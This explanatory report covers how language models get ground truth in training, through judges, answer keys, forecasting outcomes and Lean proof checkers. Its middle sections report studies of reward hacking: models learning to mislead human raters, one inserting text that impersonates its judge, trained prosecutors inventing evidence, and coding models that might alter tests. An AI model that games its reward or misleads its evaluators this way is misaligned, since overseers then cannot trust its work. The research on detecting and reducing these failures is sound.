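# Prediction of future events and formal proof as sources of ground truth for training language models

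## How language models are trained and who decides what is right

Ground truth is the correct answer against which developers score a language model's output during training, and it is fixed independently of that output. Developers correct language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mostly by having people or other models judge their outputs, and both can accept false answers. Researchers have therefore turned to two other sources of ground truth: events that happen after a model has answered, and formal proofs, which a computer program checks step by step. Both are used to calculate a reward, a number assigned to each output, and the training procedure adjusts the model to increase it. Rewards come late in training, after the model has learned a great deal from existing text.

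### Pretraining

In the first stage, pretraining, the model reads text and predicts each next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. After each prediction, the training procedure slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens from web pages and e-books.

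This procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. The model learns what people write, so a mistake repeated on many pages becomes a likely continuation. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the training text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths".

Cleaner text would help only in part, because pretraining produces falsehoods even when every sentence in the text is correct, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Any language model can also sort statements into valid and invalid ones, if a statement counts as valid when the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model's error rate in writing is then, roughly, at least twice its error rate in sorting. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot reliably sort birthday claims about people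 whose birthdays it has never read, and it will write wrong ones too. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because these appear many times in the text. The bound applies to a model straight out of pretraining, and later training can lower the error rate, though not to zero so far. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

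### Reinforcement learning

A pretrained model continues text, which is not the same as answering a question well. Developers usually fine-tune it first on examples of good answers, which it learns to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model then writes its own answers, a judge scores each one, and the training procedure makes the higher-scoring answers more probable. The judge can be a person, another model or a simple program.

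*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the school problem of finding the value of *c* for which the equation *x*² − 10*x* + *y*² + 6*y* + *c* = 0 describes a circle of radius 1. Completing the square gives (*x* − 5)² + (*y* + 3)² = 34 − *c*. The right-hand side must equal 1, so *c* is 33. Suppose a model produces four answers, and a program scores each one 1 if its final answer is 33 and 0 otherwise.

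| Sampled answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 33, by a correct derivation | 1 | +1 |
| 35, after a sign error | 0 | −1 |
| 34, after setting the radius to zero | 0 | −1 |
| 33, after two slips that cancel out | 1 | +1 |

The average reward is 0.5. The last column shows the advantage, which is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation (here also 0.5). The update then raises the probability of the words in the first and fourth answers and lowers that of the words in the other two. This is the core of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), where "policy" is the usual term for the model being trained. The full formula also limits how much a single update can gain from changing the model, and it penalizes drifting far from a reference copy.

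If only one of the four answers had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.7 and that of each wrong answer about −0.6, so training strongly reinforces a rare success. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. Larger groups make this less likely. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) sampled four answers per question, and DeepSeek sampled sixteen.

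The procedure never shows the model a correct derivation. The reward is its only signal about right and wrong, and training reinforces the fourth answer, which was right by luck, exactly as much as the first, which was soundly reasoned.

### Three kinds of judge

Human raters were the standard choice for several years. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same request and mark the better one. They read the whole answer, so they can reward clarity, tone and attention to what the user wanted, but they can reward correctness only as far as they can check it. In the Science News article *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, one researcher said that human preferences are an imperfect fit for reward-based training because they are subjective.

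Human judgements are also expensive. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), 51 lawyers gave 1,539 scores and 1,530 pairwise preferences on answers to 30 legal tasks. Their time was worth about $48,500, or roughly $16 a judgement. Simple labels cost far less. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech in TikTok comments, a human label cost about 8 cents. But reinforcement learning needs many scores. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model from 2025, was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers in each, or about 5.3 million answers. Scoring them all at the lawyers' rate would have cost more than $80 million.

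Developers therefore usually collect a limited number of human comparisons between answers, instead of asking people to score every answer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those comparisons. The reward model then scores the millions of answers the language model produces during training.

A judge model takes the substitution further by making the comparisons too. In the hate-speech study, a label from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. DeepSeek used a judge model when it trained R1, the finished model that followed R1-Zero, to be helpful. It instructed DeepSeek-V3 to write its own answer first, then compare two candidate answers for mistakes, relevance and concision. DeepSeek repeated each comparison four times, shuffling the order of the answers, because judge models tend to favour one position. It kept only pairs with a clear winner and ensured that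 winning and losing answers had similar lengths overall. It then trained the reward model on the 66,000 pairs that remained.

Judge models do not weigh text the same way human raters do. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested both on pairs of answers, one formatted in markdown (headings, bullets, bold type) and the other written in plain prose. Two human annotators preferred the formatted answer 57% of the time, while four of five judge models preferred it 17 to 40 percentage points more often. The human sample was only 30 pairs, so the size of each gap is uncertain, though its direction is fairly clear.

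Training rewards a model for exploiting such a bias. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model's outputs exploit flaws in the reward to score well without being good. DeepSeek saw this with its helpfulness reward, which kept rising while the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, got worse. The company therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of R1's final training stage. A well-written falsehood can also persuade both human raters and judge models.

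The third kind of judge is a fixed check. A program compares the final answer with a stored one, or runs the model's code on test cases. Each check takes a little computing time and no human time. Preparation takes more work, because somebody has to supply the answers. For R1, DeepSeek gathered about 26,000 mathematics questions with reference answers, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 15,000 logic puzzles and 17,000 programming problems. The programming problems came from contest sites that do not publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an older model write programs to generate test cases. It then discarded tests that correct solutions failed, and selected those that caught incorrect ones. A fixed check therefore relies on a good deal of human and model judgement, exercised before training starts.

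A fixed check is also narrow. It ignores the reasoning, which is why the fourth answer in the table scored 1, and a program can pass every test and still be wrong on an untested input. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives conditions under which, if a check accepts some wrong answers, the reward rises during training while the share of correct answers falls. In general, the information available during training is not enough to detect this, and the remedy tested in the paper relies on separate audits of correctness.

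Scoring answers only as right or wrong also encourages guessing, as it does on school exams. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a wrong answer, so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues make this point about the tests developers use to compare models, and it also applies to training rewards. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 50%. If a wrong answer loses three points, the chance must exceed 75%.

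### Verifiable rewards

A verifiable reward is a reward from a fixed check, and training on such rewards is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) expresses the reward as a function match(*y*, *ŷ*), where *y* is the known correct answer and *ŷ* is the model's output. The function returns 1 if the output meets the condition for correctness and 0 otherwise.

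DeepSeek-R1 is the well-known early success. The experiment behind it, R1-Zero, started from the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3 and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting its reasoning and answer in marked sections. DeepSeek did not use reward models for the reasoning tasks because it had found them prone to reward hacking in long training runs. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The answers grew much longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent, although the model was not directly rewarded for self-correction.

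The jump in the score is weaker evidence that the model learned new knowledge than it might seem, because the base model already solved some of the problems and GRPO can only strengthen answers that appear in the sample. DeepSeek concluded that the pretrained model already had the potential, and that hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power brought it out.

R1-Zero was less impressive outside the subjects with checkable answers, and its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. It scored 53.6 on ArenaHard, a test of general requests judged by GPT-4. DeepSeek then added conversational examples, more fine-tuning and, at the end, the preference rewards, and the finished R1 scored 92.3. Because a model judged the test, some of the gain could reflect preferences common to judge models. However, human voters on the comparison site Chatbot Arena also placed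 R1 joint first in January 2025, in a ranking that corrects for style. The work from R1-Zero through R1 cost about $294,000 in computing time, excluding the base model.

Other developers quickly adopted the method. A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" and linked it to almost all of that year's work on reinforcement learning for language models. By November 2026, *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) had credited verifiable rewards with the recent progress of reasoning models. It noted that the check is exact in mathematics and code but is a proxy nearly everywhere else.

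DeepSeek divided tasks the same way for its next generation of models. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained specialist models with GRPO and then taught a single model to reproduce what more than ten of them could do. Simple rules or test cases still scored the tasks that are easy to verify. For the rest, DeepSeek wrote rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer, and had the model under training apply them to its own outputs. This required few human annotations, and DeepSeek describes the scoring as highly robust. But because the same network writes and scores the answers, a false belief in it can affect both. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the other models with rubric-like criteria in their training or data preparation, often only partly documented.

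Exact checks cover only part of mathematics. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training questions because it is difficult to determine whether they are correct. Tang and colleagues call data unverifiable when no reasonably simple automatic procedure can confirm the answer, and their main example is a long proof in ordinary prose, which takes an expert to judge. People and judge models can still be used when there is no answer key, because they can score anything. Proof checkers and real-world outcomes also need no key in advance. A proof checker can accept a formal proof of a statement that nobody has proved before, and a forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. Turtel and colleagues trained a model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Polymarket and rewarded its probabilities according to what then happened.

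## What it means for a signal to be beyond argument

The case for training language models on events and proofs has four premises:

1. A model that earns its reward from a persuadable judge learns to persuade.
2. Some verdicts do not depend on persuasion.
3. Training on those verdicts rewards being right, so the model becomes right more often.
4. The habit carries over to questions that have no such verdict.

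Premises 3 and 4 are predictions about what training does to a model. Testing them requires evidence from models trained on proofs and outcomes, which this report covers later. If premise 4 is false, the training could still produce better provers and forecasters, but it would help little with questions in ethics or political strategy. Premises 1 and 2 are about the sources of ground truth.

### Judges that wording can sway

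A judge is persuadable if wording alone can win its approval for a false answer. Language models are often persuadable. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models multiple-choice questions and then argued for a wrong option over three turns. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.3%, and it rose to 93.5% when they argued for the right option instead. Correctness still made some difference, since GPT-4o abandoned 85% of its wrong answers but only 51% of its right ones. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B abandoned nearly all its answers, right or wrong. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) similarly reports that a casual, assertive rebuttal changed models' answers 84.5% of the time, though less often when the first answer was right.

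During training, a model judge usually reads an answer once and scores it, without any conversation. Newer models make serious mistakes in that setting too. One algebra problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how well models grade university mathematics, asks for a proof of a false statement. Some models "proved" it by asserting that polynomials in two variables have a property they lack. Human graders gave these proofs 0 out of 1, but nearly every leading model judge gave them 0.9. On other faulty problems, judges took marks off solvers that had noticed the fault and offered a counterexample.

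A grading error rate that may be tolerable in a classroom can be too high for training. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) reports that GPT-5 passed seven of 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems. Taking the majority of five gradings didn't help, and neither did giving GPT-5 a correct solution. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever passes, and when correct proofs are rare, most of the proofs that pass may be wrong.

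### What training does with the weakness

The best-known experiment with human judges is *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, with rewards that imitated human approval. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program. They approved the models' outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often than before training, though correctness barely changed. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people thought to run. Models trained on actual correctness misled people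 far less.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* describes serious faults that Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found by examining the original study's code. The reward model never saw the passages, and the model in training saw extracts so short that it could not have worked out the answers to 86–88% of the questions. When they repeated one of the three set-ups with full passages, a newer model and room to reason, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. Cutting the passages again brought accuracy back to near chance but did not bring back the reward hacking, so the short extracts cannot fully explain it. They ran no human study, and they accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. Their work mainly casts doubt on the size of the original effect, because the original model had almost no way to earn approval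 by being right, which left only persuasion.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, puts that point into a formula. Suppose a model answers correctly with frequency *a*, and the judge accepts a share *t* of right answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. Then

pass rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *a*) × *f*

Training pushes the pass rate up. It can do this by making the model more accurate (raising *a*) or by making its mistakes more convincing (raising *f*), and the reward is the same either way. Because the pass rate cannot exceed 1, it can exceed accuracy by at most 1 − *a*.

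Zhou tested this on grade-school arithmetic problems. A small Qwen3 model answered the problems, judged its own answers without an answer key and learned from its own verdicts. Its answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. The pass rate, meaning the share of answers the model accepted, rose from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20%. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the correct one, accuracy rose by about three points and the gap between pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The persuadable reward therefore caused the inflation, not the training algorithm. The effect was much weaker when the model could reason at length, with accuracy starting at 84% and a gap of about nine points.

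Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran a larger version at Google DeepMind, with harder mathematics and a judge weaker than the model it judged. The reward rose throughout training, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The model had started to insert text impersonating the judge, and less than a third of the way through training it was doing so in about 90% of cases. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. When the reward came from an answer key instead, accuracy reached 77.3%.

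So premise 1 is too strong if it means that a persuadable judge teaches only persuasion, because DeepMind's model did get better at mathematics at first. But a developer without an answer key cannot tell when the improvement stops.

Several attempts to solve this problem with better judges have disappointed. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used judges that reason before they score. A model with 8 billion parameters still learned to write outputs that deceived stronger judges, and it won about 90% of its comparisons on a creative-writing test. Zhou accepted an answer only if three models from different developers all approved it, but 55% of the wrong answers still passed.

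Giving model judges more detailed instructions has a different weakness. In a medical experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), judges with a list of criteria preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts. Without the list, the same class of judges preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had learned to satisfy the criteria at the expense of qualities the list left out.

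Two remedies worked better. Kenton and colleagues trained the model to criticize its own solutions in a kind of debate before the judge. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. They had to limit the length of the criticism, because otherwise the critic misled the judge too. Zhou made the judge commit to its own answer before considering the model's, and the share of wrong answers it accepted fell from 71.9% to 1.2%. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only if it has reached the same wrong answer itself. But it has to be able to solve the problem, so the method is least useful for problems that the model can solve and the judge can't.

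The effect is starkest when persuasion is the whole reward. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), models played the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and was rewarded for how much it raised a juror model's belief that the defendant should be convicted. With a sceptical juror, the average increase, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.49 before training and 0.86 after it. Invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six, and they became more common in conversations about house viewings and nutrition too, on which the models had not trained. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in belief, so the reward did not require lying, but it did not penalize it either. The trained models became worse at recognizing their own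 inventions as false, which suggests that such training can damage a model's grasp of the facts as well as its honesty.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) found the same tendency with simulated audiences. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful.

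Evidence from real people is more mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults. In one, a model generated at least 12 drafts of each reply, and a reward model picked the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This made open models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. The falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more factual claims, because telling a model to use fabricated information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

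Together, the experiments support premise 1 as a tendency, which is strongest where a model is often wrong and its judge cannot work out the answer alone. Most of the direct evidence comes from model judges, and the most prominent study of human judges has serious flaws.

### Why outcomes and proofs resist persuasion

Suppose that in May a model gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates in June. Whether the model supports that figure with a brilliant analysis or a muddled one, the bank makes the same decision and the model receives the same reward.

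Someone still has to establish what the bank did. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) uses a resolver, the person or system that determines how a forecasting question turned out. Its resolver is a language model that reads news from after the forecast. The resolver can make mistakes, but the forecasting model cannot persuade it, because the resolver never sees the forecast or the reasoning behind it.

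Turtel and colleagues describe such mistakes as noise, but they could be systematic. If a resolver tended to count announced mergers as completed ones, for example, a model could learn to predict completions that never happened. Hiding the forecast from the resolver keeps the model from persuading it but does not prevent these errors.

A proof checker, by contrast, reads what the model writes. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the model writes its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from fixed rules. One rule allows the model to conclude B from A and "A implies B". If the model has established only A and "A implies C", the kernel rejects the step to B, however confident the surrounding text is. The false claim about polynomials that the model judges scored at 0.9 would fail here, because the model would have to prove the claim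 before using it.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a guide to using language models in economic theory, recommends verification from "a source the prover cannot satisfy by agreement", and gives a proof assistant's kernel as an example. Unless the kernel has an error, a proof it accepts shows that the formal statement follows from the axioms.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post about the DeepMind experiment, suggest that strong optimization will find and exploit flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something in the training prevents it. Resolvers and kernels are fixed sources of reward too, but a flaw in a kernel is a programming error, which a programmer can correct. A judge's openness to argument is harder to remove, because the judge needs it to recognize a good argument. GPT-4o could not have reached 93.5% in the persuasion experiment if it had ignored everything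 it read.

### Four properties for comparing signals

Calling a signal "objective" hides differences that matter in training. Four properties make them easier to see:

- **Independence of the model:** nothing the model writes can improve the verdict except a better answer.
- **New information:** the verdict contains something that neither the model nor its developers knew when it answered.
- **Finality:** later argument or evidence will not overturn the verdict.
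- **Coverage:** the range of questions that the signal can settle.

| Signal | Independence of the model | New information | Finality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rater or judge model | Low | Little | Low | Almost any question |
| Expert consensus | High if experts settle the answer beforehand | Little | Medium | Questions on which experts agree |
| The model's agreement with itself | None | None | Low | Any question with comparable answers |
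| Answer key | High | None | High, unless the key is wrong | Questions somebody has already answered |
| Program tests | High, if the model cannot alter them | How the code behaves on the tested inputs | High for those inputs | Code |
| Proof checker | High | Whether the proof is valid | High, given the axioms | Formal statements |
| Real-world outcome | High, if the forecast does not affect the event | What happened | High once the result is clear | Questions with an observable result by a set date |

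Expert consensus is the signal most easily mistaken for one beyond argument. For their reading questions, Wen and colleagues treated as correct the consensus of three to five people who had answered each question with no time limit. The models could not influence those people, because they had finished before the experiment began. But experts can share a mistake, and adding more of them helps only if their mistakes differ. Zhou measured shared mistakes in the jury of three model judges. All three accepted the same 581 wrong answers, whereas about 497 would be expected if their errors were independent. Experts who read the model's arguments before they agree can also be persuaded by those arguments.

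A model's agreement with itself is an even weaker signal, because a model can be consistently wrong. Some training methods sample many answers and reward the most common one. The correct answer to the circle problem is 33, but a model that usually makes the same sign error will answer 35 more often than 33. Rewarding the most common answer will then train it to answer 35 every time.

Persuasive wording can't change the grade given by an answer key or a proof checker, but an answer key cannot reward a discovery, and the model learns any mistake the key contains. Proofs and events can both reveal things nobody knew. A proof shows what the axioms already implied, while an event's outcome shows something about the world that reasoning alone could not have guaranteed.

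Program tests come closest to proofs, because code runs mechanically, unaffected by the comments around it. But tests can leave some inputs unchecked, while a proof can cover every possible input. Wen and colleagues' models exploited that gap after being rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton also point out that a coding model might find a way to change the tests, which would then no longer be an independent check.

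### Who proposes such signals, and the main reply

Advocates want signals of this kind for different reasons. Turtel and colleagues object to judge models mainly because a judge that re-evaluates the forecaster's information only adds another opinion on the same evidence, and its biases pass into the reward. An outcome adds evidence the forecaster didn't have. This objection would apply even if rhetoric could not sway the judge.

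In "Welcome to the Era of Experience" (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, propose that AI agents should learn from the consequences of their actions, with rewards that come from the environment instead of human prejudgement. They are concerned with the limits of human knowledge, since people who score an idea before anyone tries it may reject one that would have worked. Silver said in a talk reported by Physics World that supplying existing human knowledge "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

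A reward from the environment can be accurate and still reward the wrong thing. A sales figure, for example, can be accurate whether or not the seller was honest. *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, disputes their view that they know, at least in outline, how to make agents trained on such rewards follow human wishes or care about human welfare.

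*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, starts from the public's need for reliable statements and proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods". These are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognized as too likely to be false. The standard is whether a statement matches the world, not whether the system believes it, because a system with an incentive to say something false could otherwise pass by coming to believe it. Evans and colleagues expect institutions to do much of the judging and warn that political interests could capture them. That danger is a reason to prefer verdicts nobody can influence, but such verdicts are not available for every disputed statement.

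The main objection to this approach is that the questions that matter most often can't be settled by a proof or by the outcome of a forecast. Forethought, a research organization, argues in *AI for AI for Epistemics* that ground truth is fairly easy to obtain for forecasting but extremely hard to obtain for conceptual research, where a clarification can feel satisfying without clarifying anything. Training on what people find helpful could then favour persuasiveness over truth. Forethought gives the example of whether digital minds are conscious. A mistake in either direction could be enormous, and neither kind of check looks likely to reveal it.

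Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that nearly every task has some element that a program cannot check. Good code, for example, should be easy to maintain as well as pass its tests. They therefore expect developers to rely more on model judges in future. Kenton and colleagues add that a judge may be worse at telling sound reasoning from plausible talk in subjective fields than in mathematics. If so, judges that can be swayed by argument are least reliable on the questions that developers have no other way to check.

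## Proof checkers as judges in training

Google DeepMind, DeepSeek and the start-up Axiom Math all use Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language. Definitions, statements and proofs are written in Lean, and compiling a file checks each proof in it against its statement.

### A proof in five lines

The code below, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, proves that if *p* and *q* both hold, then *q* and *p* both hold.

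```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro both
  apply And.intro
  · exact both.right
  · exact both.left
```

The top line states the theorem. `Prop` declares that *p* and *q* are propositions, ∧ means "and", and → means "implies". The proof starts after `by`. Each line of it is a tactic, a command that changes the goal (what remains to be proved).

| Tactic | Effect | Remaining goal |
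|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | | *p* ∧ *q* → *q* ∧ *p* |
| `intro both` | Assumes *p* ∧ *q* and names the assumption "both" | *q* ∧ *p* |
| `apply And.intro` | Splits the "and" into its two halves | *q*, and separately *p* |
| `exact both.right` | Supplies *q* from the right half of the assumption | *p* |
| `exact both.left` | Supplies *p* from the left half | None |

If a model wrote the last two lines in the wrong order, Lean would report an error, because the proof would supply *p* where the goal is *q*.

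As the tactics run, they build a single expression called a proof term. Here it is a function that takes a proof of *p* ∧ *q* and returns the two halves in reverse order. The kernel then checks that this term proves the statement, a division of labour also described in *Lecture 4 — Introduction to Lean*, from a university course. Tactics can therefore be arbitrarily elaborate. One of them, `grind`, proves the theorem above in one line by automated search, and if it had a bug, the kernel should reject the faulty term. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) notes that nobody has to read a proof that passes, but somebody still has to make sure that the formal statement is the intended one.

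A training reward needs a few more checks, because Lean lets people leave proofs unfinished. A mathematician can write `sorry` in place of a proof to assume a result and carry on. A model could exploit this to "prove" anything. Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, a study from the Swiss university EPFL, therefore reject any proof that contains `sorry`, adds its own axiom or proves a statement other than the one assigned.

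### Why checking is cheap

A proof checker follows only one sequence of steps, but a prover has to choose among many. If the prover considers six tactics at each step of a 20-step proof, there are about 3.7 quadrillion possible sequences.

Milikic and colleagues timed Lean on 10,000 existing proofs. Running 64 Lean processes in parallel, they checked a proof every 0.18 seconds, or about 11 seconds of one process's time per proof. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's prover, can spend the equivalent of 500 days on one of Google's AI chips searching for a single proof. The hardware differs, so the comparison is rough, but finding a proof can take millions of times as much computing time as checking one.

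Some checks still take a lot of computing power or memory. A very short proof can require the kernel to do a long calculation, and a very long proof takes a lot of memory. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard describes trying to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which has 13 million lines of code. His own computer ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude had completed the formalization in eleven days.

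### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a model trained with Lean as the judge of its proofs. The method follows AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof tries to prove a formal statement instead of winning a game, and its moves are tactics.

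The network has 3 billion parameters, which is small for a language model. It first trained on 300 billion tokens of text, then on 300,000 examples from Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, each pairing a goal with the tactic a human had used on it. That taught the network to write plausible tactics, but Mathlib is too small to teach it to solve hard problems.

DeepMind needed many more problems, but not their solutions. It fine-tuned a version of its Gemini model to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. This produced about 80 million formal statements, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2025), Nature Asia's press release on the paper. Some translations were bound to be wrong, but a mistranslated problem is still useful for training, because AlphaProof only has to prove or disprove the formal statement it receives and can earn its reward either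 way. The training settings assign half of the attempts to disproof.

For each statement, AlphaProof searches for a proof in Lean. Its network proposes six tactics for the current goal and estimates how promising each resulting position is, and the search spends more time on the promising ones. When a tactic splits a goal, as `And.intro` does above, AlphaProof has to prove every part. If Lean accepts a complete proof, training makes the network more likely to choose the tactics that worked. AlphaProof then searches again with the stronger network and solves harder problems.

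In the settings that Hubert and colleagues published, AlphaProof starts each problem with a budget of 250 simulated lines of search and increases it by 17% after each failure, so it takes 27 failures to reach the limit of 16,000. Problems that AlphaProof has fully proved get a thousandth of the weight of those it classes as interesting, and disproved ones get none. This weighting avoids the waste that occurs in GRPO when every answer in a group is right.

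When AlphaProof still can't prove a problem, it generates millions of variants of that problem and trains on them. A participant in a Lean forum relayed examples from an interview with DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli (Zulip Chat Archive, 2024): the same claim for even numbers only, for rational numbers, or for numbers below some limit. Easier variants yield proofs, and therefore rewards, when the original yields none. The method depends on Lean being able to check proofs without an answer key.

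The table gives the share of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems that AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computing per problem. A TPU is a Google AI chip. The last two rows include training on variants.

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
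| 50 TPU-days | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 TPU-days | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

Performance improved greatly on number theory problems and much less on combinatorics problems. Lean checks proofs equally reliably in both fields, but this does little to help training if the search rarely finds a correct proof.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, including the hardest of the contest, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, and neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) gives their combined score as 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. No AI system had reached medal standard before. The systems had easier conditions than the contestants. People translated the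 problems into Lean by hand, because at a contest the formal statement has to match the original. Some solutions also took up to three days, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours.

### Rewards for whole proofs and single steps

A model can be trained on Lean's verdicts without AlphaProof's elaborate search. In *DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5*, Xin, Ren and colleagues (2025) used these verdicts directly as the reward in reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole proof, and Lean accepts or rejects it. The GRPO procedure is the same as for the circle problem, except that the reward depends on every step of the proof and not only on the final answer, so a proof with two errors that cancel out scores 0.

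Milikic and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters in one pass through about 21,800 problems, with Lean as the judge. They tested it on miniF2F, a standard set of 488 competition mathematics problems. With one attempt at each problem, the model solved 53.8% before this training and 62.4% after it. This supports premise 3, that rewarding correct work makes a model correct more often, at least for formal proofs. But with 32 attempts per problem, the share it solved fell slightly, from 72.8% to 71.3%. The model had become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but it did not solve a wider range of problems.

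More recent systems also use Lean outside training. According to Aarhus University, AlphaProof Nexus, which Google DeepMind presented in May 2026, has settled long-standing open problems, each with a computer-checked proof. The strongest provers now tend to be agents built around general-purpose models such as Gemini Pro. Such an agent can read Lean's error messages and try again, so the feedback helps it even when the underlying model stays the same.

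Those error messages contain more information than a reward of 0 or 1. In one failed attempt in the EPFL study, the model had to prove that *x* = 5 from the equation 3/2/3 = *x*/10. It first proved that 3/2/3 equals 1/2, and Lean accepted that. When it tried to substitute 1/2 into the equation, Lean reported that it could not find the expression to replace. The substitution is valid in ordinary arithmetic, but Lean treats bare numerals as whole numbers unless the context indicates otherwise, and whole-number division rounds down. The model had therefore proved that 0 equals 0, which has no bearing on the real numbers in the equation.

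A whole-proof reward gives this attempt 0, just as it would a page of nonsense. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, give separate credit to each tactic:

- If Lean accepts the whole proof, every tactic scores 1.
- If the proof fails, the tactics before the first error get one fixed score.
- The tactic with the first error, and everything after it, get another fixed score.

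Later tactics count as failures even if Lean has no complaint about them, because the model wrote them on top of an invalid step.

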